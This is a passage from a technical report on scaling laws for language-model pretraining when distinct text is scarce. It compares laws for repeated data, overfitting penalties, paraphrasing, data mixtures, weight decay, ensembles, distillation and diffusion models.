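|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 U | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 U | 82% |
| 8 | 6.6 U | 63% |
| 16 | 10.6 U | 38% |
| 40 | 15.2 U | 8% |
| Unlimited | 16.4 U | 0% |

Four passes give 93% as many effective tokens as the same amount of fresh text, which is why they perform almost as well. After 40 passes, all further passes combined would add only 8% more effective tokens. Under this law, no amount of repetition can do better than a single pass over 16.4 times as much text.

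The law likewise gives diminishing returns to parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for U tokens, with a constant of 5.3. Excess parameters lose their value sooner than repeated tokens do, so the law implies that most extra compute should go to more passes over the text.

The formula assumes that loss only falls as passes are added, so it cannot describe the rises that Muennighoff and colleagues observed. On 100 million tokens, the loss of every model they plotted rose at around 200 passes before falling again, a pattern known as double descent. They therefore removed most such runs before fitting. They left harm from excess passes out of the formula because they expected suitable safeguards against overfitting to prevent it.

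### A ceiling that depends on the run

Qin and colleagues kept the exponential formula but let R* vary. They first fitted the 2022 law to single-pass runs. For each run with repeats, they then calculated how many fresh tokens would have given the same loss. The extra effective tokens levelled off as passes accumulated, at a height that changed from one set-up to another. Their fit for repetition is

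R* = e^10.93 × (U/N)^−0.42 × N^−0.41

For a model of 30 million parameters at 20 distinct tokens per parameter, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The logarithm of U/N is 3.00, which contributes −0.42 × 3.00 = −1.26.
2. The logarithm of N is 17.2, which contributes −0.41 × 17.2 = −7.06.
3. The logarithm of R* is 10.93 − 1.26 − 7.06 = 2.61, so R* is about 14.

Unlimited repetition thus adds about 14U to the first pass, for a total of nearly 15U. The same steps give the other rows below. The losses are in nats and follow from the paper's constants. The largest model in the experiments had 600 million parameters, so the last row is an extrapolation.

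| Model size (N) | Distinct tokens (U) | R* | Ceiling on effective tokens | Loss after one pass | Loss after unlimited passes | Loss with unlimited fresh text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 600 million | 13.6 | 14.6 U | 5.44 | 3.70 | 2.92 |
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 5.0 U | 2.71 | 2.36 | 2.02 |
| 3 billion | 60 billion | 2.1 | 3.1 U | 2.12 | 1.99 | 1.78 |

Reaching 90% of R* takes 2.3 × R* extra passes, or about 31, 9 and 5 for the three models.

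Qin and colleagues describe the ceiling, R*, as falling with both model size and tokens per parameter. The two exponents in their formula are almost equal, so N nearly cancels and R* is proportional to U^−0.42 × N^0.01. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, a larger model has more text to train on, and with the fitted constants, that extra text accounts for the whole fall in R*. On the same 600 million tokens, a model of 600 million parameters would have an R* of 14, like the small model. However, the 95% intervals on the exponents (−0.71 to −0.15 and −0.55 to −0.35) are too wide to rule out a real effect of model size in either direction.

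### The compute-bound, data-bound and model-bound regions

The three loss columns correspond to three curves that Qin and colleagues draw for a model of fixed size, with loss plotted against distinct tokens:

- The upper curve is the loss after a single pass, E + A/N^α + B/U^β.
- The middle curve is the loss after unlimited passes, which replaces U with U(1 + R*).
- The lowest is a horizontal line at E + A/N^α, the loss with unlimited fresh text.

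A run between the upper and middle curves is compute-bound, because more passes over the text still lower its loss. Once it reaches the middle curve, its loss can't fall any further on the same text. The region between that curve and the horizontal line is data-bound, because the model needs new text to reach it. At the horizontal line, the run is model-bound. Measured losses of a 30-million-parameter model followed the predicted middle curve.

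The height of each region is the most that the corresponding remedy can reduce the loss. For the 30-million-parameter model in the table, more passes could reduce it by up to 1.74 nats and new text by up to a further 0.78. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the limits are 0.13 and 0.21 nats. Compute is therefore a good substitute for text at small scale but a poor one at larger scale.

The map assumes that N is fixed. With the same constants, a 600-million-parameter model trained without limit on the small model's 600 million tokens would reach 2.80 nats, compared with 3.70 for the small model. A run on the middle curve may therefore still improve a great deal if more compute is used to train a larger model. It is data-limited in this report's sense only if a larger model would not help much either.

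How far the law extends is uncertain. When Qin and colleagues fitted it only to models with 14 and 30 million parameters, it predicted the losses of models with 60 to 600 million parameters with a typical error of 8%. At a loss of 2.5, that is about 0.2 nats, more than the entire compute-bound region of the 3-billion-parameter model. A law with a constant R* fitted their repeated runs with an error about 40% larger.

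Their smallest runs may also have inflated the ceiling. The listed settings include batches of about 2 million tokens and a warmup of 1 billion tokens. If every run used these settings, a single pass over 30 million tokens took only 14 steps and ended during warmup. When too few optimizer steps keep the loss high, a repeated token is as useful as a fresh one. R* would then look too high for small datasets and would appear to fall too steeply with scale.

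Muennighoff and colleagues' runs provide a rough check at larger scale. For their model with 4.2 billion parameters and 12 billion distinct tokens, four passes are equivalent to 3.1 U of fresh text under the formula, which implies a loss about 0.04 nats higher than training on the same number of fresh tokens. They found a negligible difference in loss between the two, so the extrapolated ceiling may be too low.

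### Laws in which overfitting raises the loss

A different way to describe repetition is to count every repeated token in full and add a separate charge for overfitting. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, arrived at this form by fitting the 2022 law to single-pass runs, predicting the repeated runs as if their text were fresh, and examining the difference. It grew faster than in proportion to the number of repeats, and it was larger for bigger models and smaller datasets. Their full law is

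L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R^δ × (N/U^γ)^κ

With δ = 1.68, κ = 1.35 and γ = 0.64, the penalty is 0.135 nats for a model of 250 million parameters trained for eight passes over 200 million tokens. Each further pass shrinks the data term but increases the penalty, so at some point another pass raises the loss.

The runs covered models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters, 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens and up to 16 passes over the data. On the repeated runs, the new law accounted for 99% of the variance in loss, compared with 58% for effective tokens with a constant ceiling. The new law had not previously been applied to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues. When refitted, it did better on those runs too, but by a smaller margin, 96% to 84%.

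Lovelace and colleagues also trained the models that the competing laws recommend for a given budget, a harder test than fitting existing runs. With 500 million distinct tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP, the choices were as follows:

| Law | Parameters | Passes | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats count as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Effective tokens and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
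| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The penalty law also did better at two smaller budgets. For half the compute and the same text, the first law's predicted optimum was 390 million parameters and eight passes, and that run reached a loss of 2.94 nats. The run at its predicted optimum for the full compute had a higher loss.

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, also include overfitting, but in a law whose loss cannot leave a fixed range:

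L = E + (L_0 − E) × h / (1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ

The three parts of h represent too few parameters, too little training and too little distinct text. The loss approaches E when all three are very small. If any of them is very large, the loss approaches L_0, the loss of a model that spreads its probability evenly over the vocabulary. The 2022 formula has no such upper bound, so its predicted loss grows without limit as the amount of data approaches zero.

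The overfitting part does not contain D, so in this law more passes can never raise the loss, but they cannot lower it below a floor set by N and U. Enlarging the model lowers that floor at first and then raises it. With the constants fitted to the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, the floor for 1.5 billion distinct tokens is lowest at about 0.9 billion parameters, where it is 2.91 nats. The lowest loss in those runs was 2.86 nats.

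Bryant and Liu tested their law on nine sets of runs, five from published language-model studies and four of their own. They held out either the runs that used the most compute or those with the most distinct data. Their law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. On the runs of Muennighoff and colleagues, its errors were 6.0% and 4.6%, against 8.3% and 6.9% for the effective-token law. One of the two exceptions involved the only language models Bryant and Liu trained themselves, on simple children's stories. For the runs that used the most compute in that set, their law's error was 18% and the effective-token law's was 8%. They did not test the laws of Qin and colleagues or Lovelace and colleagues.

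### What each law predicts for the same extra compute

Comparing the laws fairly requires constants fitted to the same text with the same tokenizer. Lovelace and colleagues and Bryant and Liu refitted their laws to the C4 runs from 2023. Lovelace and colleagues also refitted the effective-token law, with R* at 23.8. No such refit exists for the varying ceiling of Qin and colleagues, so the table below represents it by the refitted effective-token law with their value of R*, which is 9.6 in this example. The example is a model with 600 million parameters and 1.5 billion distinct training tokens. Losses are in nats.

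| Passes | All text fresh | Constant ceiling | Varying ceiling | Overfitting penalty | Law saturating at both ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.90 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 3.27 | 3.29 | 3.31 | 3.28 | 3.14 |
| 16 | 2.90 | 2.96 | 3.05 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| 32 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 3.00 | 2.91 | 2.96 |
| 64 | 2.69 | 2.84 | 3.00 | 2.96 | 2.95 |
| Unlimited | 2.39 | 2.82 | 3.00 | rises | 2.93 |

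Up to four passes, the first four columns agree to within 0.04 nats. The last column starts lower because its law was fitted separately to the single-pass runs. The predictions diverge with more passes. Quadrupling the compute by going from 16 passes to 64 lowers the loss by a little over 0.12 nats with a constant ceiling, by about 0.05 with the varying ceiling and by about 0.04 in the saturating law. Under the penalty law, the loss reaches its minimum at about 34 passes and returns to its 16-pass value by 64. These differences are small compared with the errors of the fits. An error of 5% is 0.15 nats here, so only runs at 64 passes or more could be used to distinguish the laws with any confidence.

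The laws also describe different measurements. Lovelace and colleagues recorded the loss at the end of training and used one learning rate for all models, so their penalty includes the loss added by training too long with unsuitable settings. Qin and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay, which removes much of that added loss. Bryant and Liu define the loss as the lowest value reached at any point in training, which cannot rise with more passes. However, the values they refitted from the C4 runs are final losses.

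Training settings matter more than the choice between two similar kinds of web text. When Lovelace and colleagues repeated their study on a heavily filtered version of their corpus, the penalty coefficient in a simpler version of their law changed by 5%. Stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small, cut it by about 70%. For the model in the table, the constants from their own runs put the best number of passes at about 7 instead of 34. The constant R* also varies, from 7.8 on their standard runs to 14 with strong weight decay, 15.4 in the original paper and 23.8 in the refit. The safe number of passes may therefore differ between laboratories' set-ups.

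The laws disagree about how model size affects the value of repetition. For a fixed stock of text, both overfitting laws predict that repetition helps less as the model grows, while the ceiling fitted by Qin and colleagues hardly changes. A grid of training runs that varied model size N at a fixed stock U, with settings tuned for every run, would settle this.

### More passes or more parameters

A developer with a fixed stock of text and growing compute can train for more passes over the text or add parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended increasing passes faster than parameters, and tested this with 25 billion distinct tokens and 9.3 × 10^21 FLOP. Their model, with 6.34 billion parameters trained for 9.7 passes, reached a loss of 2.359 nats, compared with 2.376 for the model sized by the 2022 law, which had 8.67 billion parameters and was trained for 7.1 passes.

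Lovelace and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and attribute the original advice to a fitting choice. The 2023 study took the constants of its base law from the C4 runs of Hoffmann and colleagues instead of fitting them to its own runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variance in the study's single-pass runs, where repetition plays no role. Refitting them to the study's own runs raises this to 99%. The constant for excess parameters then rises from 5.3 to about 3,300, which means extra parameters lose almost no value. Under the refitted law, it is therefore better to train larger models for fewer passes.

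The refit is statistically convincing, but the one large direct comparison still favours the smaller model. With the constants from Lovelace and colleagues' runs, the larger model should have finished about 0.05 nats ahead, but it finished 0.017 behind. That margin is no bigger than the variation between repeated runs that Kaplan and colleagues reported, and the prediction extrapolates to models eight times larger than any in the fit. Lovelace and colleagues' own tests favour larger models more clearly, by 0.02 to 0.14 nats, but at budgets several hundred times smaller and with settings that make repetition harmful. The best split of compute between parameters and passes at large scale remains an open question. An experimenter who tries to diagnose a limit only by adding passes may mistake a shortage of parameters for a shortage of text.

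### Paraphrased text

Developers can have another model rewrite the text instead of repeating it. Qin and colleagues used a 1.7-billion-parameter language model to produce up to 16 versions of each document, as questions, FAQs, tables, or mathematical and encyclopedic text. They trained on the originals and rewrites together in one pass and fitted the same formula for the ceiling. The exponents, −1.52 for U/N and −1.30 for N, are much steeper than for repetition.

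| Model size, at 20 distinct tokens per parameter | Ceiling with repetition | Ceiling with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 15 U | 36 U |
| 94 million | 10 U | 9 U |
| 600 million | 5 U | 1.7 U |

At this ratio, paraphrasing is significantly better for models below about 50 million parameters, and repetition is significantly better for models above about 190 million. For a model with 600 million parameters, repetition is significantly better above about eight distinct tokens per parameter, and the two are indistinguishable below that. Qin and colleagues extrapolate that paraphrasing gives no benefit for models with 7 billion parameters or more.

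Their accounts leave out the compute used for rewriting. Generating a token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 billion FLOP, while training a 30-million-parameter model on it takes 0.18 billion. Where paraphrasing has its clearest advantage, rewriting therefore takes about 19 times as much compute as training, unless many training runs share the rewrites. The rewriting model was also trained on text outside the fixed stock and may pass on some of that knowledge, so the gain may not come from compute alone.

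The limits apply to one fairly small rewriting model and four styles. Qin and colleagues cite other studies reporting that rewritten web text speeds up training by a factor of 3 to 10. A speed-up is different from a ceiling, because a run can reach a given loss sooner without being able to reach a lower loss eventually.

### One scarce domain in a mixture

Often only part of the training text is scarce. A developer may have 50 million tokens of a small language, or of specialised mathematics, and practically unlimited English web text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (Sedova, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 runs of this case, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, excluding embeddings. If the scarce domain has U_s distinct tokens and makes up a share h of the D tokens processed, the model sees the domain's text r = hD/U_s times. The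 share must be large enough for the model to see enough of the domain, but small enough that repetition does not make it overfit.

In the main experiments, the scarce domain was German and the abundant one was English. The number of repeats that gave the lowest German loss rose with the training budget and reached 15 to 20. With 50 million German tokens available, the best share of German in the training tokens was 9.5% for the smallest model and 1.9% for a model with 539 million parameters. At the study's training length of 100 tokens per parameter, both shares come to about 20 repeats. Larger models began to overfit sooner but reached a lower loss before overfitting.

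Sedova and colleagues contrast these 15 to 20 repeats with the four passes usually recommended for a single source. But four is the number of passes up to which repeated text is still nearly as good as fresh text, whereas 15 to 20 is the number at which the loss is lowest. In the 2023 runs on a single source, the loss also kept falling well beyond four passes. Fresh English text probably protects the model against overfitting, but this comparison does not show by how much.

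Their law applies the effective-token formula to the scarce domain only:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × U_s × [1 + r_1 × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/r_1))]

L = E + A/D_eff^α + γh

Here L is the loss on the scarce domain, τ is the value of a token from that domain relative to a general one, and r_1 corresponds to R*. General text never repeats, so its contribution keeps growing after the scarce text's contribution has levelled off. Such a run is data-limited in German and compute-limited in English.

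The law explained 95% of the weighted variance in German losses in the second half of training when fitted to the first half. For a larger model than any in the fit, it explained 65%. Using the law to choose the share of scarce text wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens compared with the best share found by experiment, while using a law that counts repeats as fresh text wasted 88%.

Abundant text from another domain can also substitute directly for missing text. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing Python code into English training data could double the number of effective tokens, even on tests that involve only natural language.

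Developers partly determine the size of the scarce stock by how strictly they filter. Sedova and colleagues took the best 1% of a web corpus by quality score, about 26 million tokens, as the scarce domain, and then relaxed the threshold. After 30 billion training tokens, the best run had a loss of 2.80 nats with the top 1% and 2.33 with a broader set extending to the top 10%. The best threshold was looser for larger training budgets. A set extending to the top 5% did best up to about 5 billion training tokens, and the top 10% set did best after that.

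## The lowest loss a fixed dataset allows when compute is unlimited

The constants in the scaling laws for repeated text depend on training settings such as weight decay. A developer with a fixed stock of text and ample compute can change those settings, train larger models, or train several models at once. The lowest loss the text allows therefore depends on these choices as well as on the number of passes.

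### Defining and estimating the limit

The data-limited asymptote is the loss that a training method approaches on a fixed dataset as compute grows without bound. The method includes the training objective, the architecture, the safeguards against overfitting and the rule for choosing settings at each model size. Xu and colleagues write L*(N, U) for the lowest held-out loss that a model of size N can reach on U distinct tokens under any settings, including any number of passes over them. The asymptote is the limit of L*(N, U) as N grows with U fixed.

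Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate this value by extrapolation:

1. Fix the text and choose several model sizes.
2. At each size, tune the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of passes until no single change lowers the loss.
3. Check that the tuned loss falls steadily as models grow. If it turns upwards, the method overfits and the curve has no limit to read off.
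4. Fit L = E_U + A/N^α to the tuned losses. The constant E_U is the estimated asymptote.

Unlike the irreducible loss E, E_U falls as the dataset grows. For 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues put E_U at 3.43 nats for their best single-model method, while their fits across datasets put E at about 1.9. Only new text or a better method could remove the difference of about 1.5 nats.

### Weight decay and the appearance of exhausted text

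The 200 million tokens came from a filtered web corpus, and the models had 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, extra passes over the data lowered the loss of a 300-million-parameter model up to a point and then raised it. Even with the learning rate and the number of passes tuned for each model, multiplying the parameters by about ten lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats, and the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters. The best loss was 3.75 nats, and an experimenter who stopped there would have concluded that the dataset allowed no lower loss.

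Stronger weight decay, which keeps parameters small, changed this result. Kim and colleagues found that the best value rose with model size, to about 30 times the usual one:

| Model size | Best passes at weight decay 0.1 | Best weight decay | Best passes at that weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 8 | 0.8 | 16 |
| 300 million | 8 | 1.6 | 16 |
| 600 million | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |
| 1.4 billion | 4 | 3.2 | 8 |

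With these settings, the loss fell with each increase in model size, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is the number of parameters in billions. The largest model has 140 times the compute-optimal number of parameters for this much text. Each size had to be tuned separately. When Kim and colleagues reused the smallest model's best weight decay for the others, the loss no longer fell steadily. Reusing its number of passes over the text made the curve level off much sooner, so poor tuning can make the loss appear to have reached its limit when it hasn't.

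### How uncertain the limit is

In the fitted formula, the largest model's loss is only about 0.035 nats above the asymptote, so the extrapolation in loss is short. Repeating the fit with three random seeds moved the asymptote by at most 0.02. But the fit has three free constants and only four points. For example, changing the exponent from 1.02 to 0.8 while keeping the curve's losses for the smallest and largest models the same lowers the asymptote to 3.40 and changes the two losses in between by less than 0.02.

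How parameters are counted matters more. For three of the four models, the named size matches the published shape if it includes the embeddings and output layer for a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. In that case, the smallest model has only about 23 million other parameters and the largest about 900 million. Fitting the published curve against those counts gives an exponent of about 0.35, close to the 0.34 that Hoffmann and colleagues found, and a limit of about 3.35. This calculation is rough because it starts from the fitted curve rather than the individual losses, but it suggests that the true uncertainty is nearer 0.1 nats than 0.02. Kim and colleagues also advise readers to treat their asymptotes as rough estimates.

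The method also assumes that no settings outside the search would work better, and that the loss follows the same curve for models far larger than any tested.

### Ensembles

A developer can also spend compute on training several models of the same size and combining them into an ensemble. The ensemble averages its members' log-probabilities and rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the members differed only in their random starting point and the order of the text. The gap between the loss and its limit shrank roughly in proportion to 1/K, where K is the number of members.

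| Method on 200 million tokens | Loss (nats) | How obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Usual weight decay, best model size | 3.75 | measured |
| Tuned weight decay, N without limit | 3.43 | extrapolated |
| 300-million-parameter members, K without limit | 3.34 | extrapolated |
| The same, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 | extrapolated |
| N and K both without limit | 3.17 | extrapolated twice |

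The best training settings for a large ensemble differ from those for a single model. The lowest limit came from members trained for twice as many passes with half the weight decay, although each overfit slightly on its own. To explain this, Kim and colleagues draw on a theory in which many different features predict the same data, a single model learns only some of them, and separately trained members learn different ones. In an early trial, Kim and colleagues trained ten members jointly, and the result beat a single model by only 0.02 nats, which fits this explanation.

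If the limit for single models is about 3.35, the untuned ensemble no longer beats it, but the tuned ensemble still does, with a measured loss of 3.32 using eight members.

To express the gains as data, Kim and colleagues fitted a law for how the standard method's best loss falls with U, using datasets of 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. They then calculated that this method would need 2.29 times as much text to match the limit for tuned weight decay, and 5.17 times as much to match the limit for the best combination. A rough calculation supports the second figure. With an irreducible loss of 1.9 and an exponent of 0.235, the reducible loss falls from 1.85 to 1.27 nats, a factor of 1.46, and 1.46^(1/0.235) is about 5. The small exponent magnifies errors, so the figure would drop below 4 if the limit were 3.27 instead of 3.17.

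Some of the gain can be shown without extrapolating to the limit. One model with 1.4 billion parameters matched the standard method trained on 2.09 times as much text, and five such models together matched it on 3.75 times as much. If each of the five trains for 16 passes, together they use about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP, some 10,000 times as much as one compute-optimal pass over the same text.

### Distillation and results on tasks

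Running an ensemble takes as much compute as running all its members, but distillation can transfer most of the gain to one small model. Kim and colleagues generated text from the eight-member ensemble and trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of nine parts generated text to one part real text. The new model reached a loss of 3.36 nats, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained directly. It kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, and its loss was below the estimated limit for single models trained directly.

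Distillation helped even with a single teacher of the same size as the student. A teacher with a loss of 3.71 produced a student with a loss of about 3.43 when the student was trained on both real and generated text, but a student trained on generated text alone reached only 4.07. The directly trained model, with a loss of 3.57, would usually be considered partly limited by its size, because larger models did better. Distillation removed much of that limit without adding parameters, so the limit that model size places on loss also depends on the training method.

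The methods that lowered loss also raised scores on three simple question-answering benchmarks, which Kim and colleagues ran only after choosing those methods. The best ensemble outscored the best model with the usual weight decay by over 9% on average. The distilled model averaged 62.2%, compared with 60.7% for the directly trained 1.4-billion-parameter model.

Kim and colleagues also continued the training of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B on mathematical text. Eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three tests, against 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. This comparison is less controlled, because smaller batches alone raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%, and the 73-billion-token run did not use them. The main text of the paper's ICLR 2026 version omits the result.

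### Two diagnoses of the same text and compute

The strong weight decay that reduced overfitting for Lovelace and colleagues also has a cost. In a single pass, a weight decay of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every budget. Their law predicted that the stronger setting would overtake on 250 million distinct tokens at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP. They then trained the model size and number of passes that the law recommended for each setting:

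| Compute (FLOP) | Loss at weight decay 0.1 | Loss at weight decay 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^18 | 3.15 | 3.13 |
| 5 × 10^18 | 3.13 | 3.08 |
| 10^19 | 3.14 | 3.01 |

With the usual setting, more than tripling the compute lowers the loss by only 0.01 nats, which looks like a data limit. With the strong setting, the same increase on the same text lowers it by 0.12 nats, so the run is still compute-limited. Part of the stagnation may come from model size, because the last run in the left column followed the law in using a 3-billion-parameter model, three times the size of the largest model used to fit the law. The pattern was similar but weaker on 500 million tokens, where tripling the compute from 10^19 FLOP lowered the loss by 0.02 nats with the usual setting and 0.12 with the strong one.

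### Diffusion language models on fixed text

Changing the training objective may also change the lowest loss a dataset allows. The usual language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the next token. A masked diffusion model hides a random share of the tokens in a passage and predicts them from the tokens on both sides. It hides different tokens each time a passage is repeated, so each repeat is a partly new prediction task. It also learns more slowly than an autoregressive model, because only the hidden tokens provide a training signal.

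*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* compared 100 models of each kind on 25, 50 and 100 million distinct tokens. After one pass over 100 million tokens at the compute-optimal size, the diffusion model was far behind, at 10.65 nats to 7.07. The best autoregressive model reached 3.71 after 50 passes, while the best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 and was still improving. The compute at which the two kinds draw level followed

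C_crit ≈ 190 × U^2.17

This puts the crossing at 4.7 × 10^19 FLOP for 100 million tokens and 1.6 × 10^21 for 500 million. Ten times as much text multiplies the compute at the crossing by about 150. Extrapolating to a trillion tokens, far outside the fitted range, would put it at 2 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly 50 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

Diffusion models also overtook autoregressive models in larger experiments. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models on 96 billion tokens, counting repeats, and varied the number of distinct tokens from 0.5 to 96 billion. The diffusion model overtook the autoregressive one during training when there were 1.5 billion distinct tokens or fewer. With 0.5 billion, it performed about as well as an autoregressive model with 1.5 billion. Diffusion overtook earlier when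 the models were larger and later when the text was better. In the largest test, a diffusion model and an autoregressive model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, made about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of mostly Python code, and the diffusion model finished ahead on the coding benchmarks.

Diffusion models are also limited by data. Ni and colleagues trained some for up to 1,000 passes over the data, and on small enough datasets the models' held-out loss eventually rose as well, sooner for larger models. They estimate that diffusion needs over 100 times as much training compute as the autoregressive approach to reach its best result.

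### Objections to the diffusion comparisons

Much of the advantage may come from a weak baseline. The comparison on 25 to 100 million tokens used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu and colleagues repeated such a comparison with models of 257 million parameters on 100 million tokens and then raised the weight decay:

| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
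| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

The gap of 0.28 nats disappears. An autoregressive loss is exact, while a diffusion loss is an upper bound on the true value, so the small reversal in the second row does not show that autoregressive models are better. The strong weight decay was also tuned for autoregressive models and reused for diffusion without retuning.

Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, investigated why diffusion models outperform autoregressive ones when data is repeated. They trained models of 0.6 billion parameters for 120 passes over 3 billion tokens and averaged their accuracy on six benchmarks. The plain autoregressive model scored 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. Hiding random input tokens during training raised the autoregressive model's score to 48.0%, which closed nearly all of the gap. Weight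 decay of 0.5 gave 49.9%, and dropout in part of the network gave 51.3%.

Ni and colleagues had also tried hidden inputs and dropout. Both helped autoregressive models but did not close the gap with diffusion models. Their test had one distinct token per parameter, compared with five in Gao and colleagues' test, so overfitting was a greater risk. Gao and colleagues also stopped at 120 passes, when a diffusion model may still have much to gain from more. No study here has fitted a loss limit for both kinds of model with weight decay tuned separately for each, so we don't know which limit is lower.

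Hiding tokens during training seems to lower the loss further than strong weight decay alone. Xu and colleagues trained autoregressive models on each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden, and added the two losses. On 100 million tokens, this lowered the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model from 3.347 to 3.317, but the loss of the smallest model, with 72 million parameters, fell by only 0.006. On datasets of 200 to 400 million tokens, they estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text.

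Loss may also be a poor guide to when more training on the same text stops helping, because it can start to rise well before benchmark scores fall. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, autoregressive models kept improving on multiple-choice tests after their held-out loss had started to rise, because the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers kept widening. Gao and colleagues found that loss began to rise after about 28 passes through the data, while benchmark scores declined only after about 84.

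### The limit belongs to a dataset and a method

These results show that whether a run is data-limited depends on the training method as well as the dataset. On 200 million tokens, the standard method reached a loss of 3.75 nats, and more passes or parameters would not lower it further. Training an ensemble on the same tokens and distilling it into a model of 300 million parameters brought the loss down to 3.36. A data-limited run can therefore become compute-limited again without new tokens if the developer switches to a better method, and it stays compute-limited until its loss nears that method's own asymptote.

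A finite text contains a finite amount of information about other text, so without outside knowledge there is some loss that no method can beat. Nobody knows how to calculate that loss. The best result achieved so far gives only an upper bound on it, and the extrapolated limits are estimates of what particular methods could achieve.

There is some evidence that the known methods overlap. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) reports that ensembles of self-distilled models, each taught by a model of the same kind, have the same limit of 3.32 nats as ordinary ensembles. Self-distillation therefore seems to provide part of an ensemble's benefit with less compute. Other kinds of generated text lowered the limit by at least another 0.12 nats, though, as with paraphrases, part of that gain may come from text outside the dataset. *q0* (2026) varies the ensemble method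 by replacing separately trained members with snapshots from a single run, each distilled into the next, and learning how to weight them.

The data laws of Kim and colleagues support a more limited version of the reply. With each of their three main methods, loss falls at almost the same rate as text is added, with exponents of 0.23 to 0.24, and approaches a similar irreducible value. If that holds, switching to a better method has about the same effect as multiplying the dataset by a fixed factor. This postpones the data limit, but further progress still requires more text or another improvement in method.

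The more serious objection is that the datasets with fitted asymptotes are small. They hold at most 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times fewer than the 15 to 45 trillion that recent open models processed. The extrapolation is also longer for the larger datasets. Most of the models tested have more parameters than the 200-million-token dataset has tokens, but none has more than 1.6 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues base their prediction of a constant gain on four dataset sizes spanning a factor of eight.

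Even if the gain persists at larger scales, developers may not have enough compute to achieve it. A developer with 15 trillion distinct tokens could copy the largest run on 200 million tokens, which used 140 times the compute-optimal number of parameters and eight passes. The model would then have about 100 trillion parameters, and training it would take roughly 8 × 10^28 FLOP, about 150 times the estimate for Grok 4. At that scale, a method's behaviour far from its asymptote matters more than the asymptote, and strong weight decay raised the loss in the single-pass runs of Lovelace and colleagues.

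## Why each limit produces a power law, and why the exponents differ

Every forecast from a scaling law depends on its exponents, which so far have come from fits. Several theories instead derive them from the structure of the data and the way training works. The theories also predict when the limiting resource changes, so measurements of that change can test them.

### Patterns that grow rarer

Suppose a language model has to learn many separate patterns, such as facts, spellings and rules of grammar. Rank them from the most common to the rarest, and let a share p_k of all predictions depend on pattern k:

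p_k = k^−(1+a) / ζ(1+a)

Here a is a positive constant, and ζ(1+a) is the number that makes the shares add up to one. This is a Zipf distribution, a shape that word frequencies in text also roughly follow. Suppose too that a prediction costs a fixed extra loss whenever the model has not learned the pattern it needs. A model that knows the n most common patterns then has a reducible loss proportional to the share of predictions that need a rarer one:

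p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + … ≈ n^−a / (a × ζ(1+a))

The loss is therefore a power law in n, and each resource limits n in its own way:

- If every pattern takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the loss falls as N^−a.
- A dataset of U examples contains pattern k about U × p_k times. Patterns for which this number is below one will mostly be missing. The rank of the rarest pattern likely to appear grows as U^(1/(1+a)), so the loss falls as U^(−a/(1+a)).

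Data has the smaller exponent because most new examples repeat patterns the model has already learned. With a = 0.5, for example, ζ(1.5) is 2.61 and the loss falls as N^−0.5 and U^−0.33. The last two columns give the share of predictions that need an unlearned pattern.

| Distinct examples (U) | Patterns common enough to appear | Unlimited model | Model with room for 5,000 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
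| 10,000 | 245 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | 1,140 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 1 million | 5,270 | 1.05% | 1.08% |
| 10 million | 24,500 | 0.49% | 1.08% |

For the smaller model, the limit switches from data to model size at about 920,000 examples. For a model with ten times the capacity, 50,000 patterns, it would switch at about 29 million. That is 32 times the data, because the boundary follows U ∝ N^(1+a). The switch is abrupt because the scarcer resource alone determines n, whereas the additive law of Hoffmann and colleagues makes it gradual.

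### From a lookup table to the skills of a network

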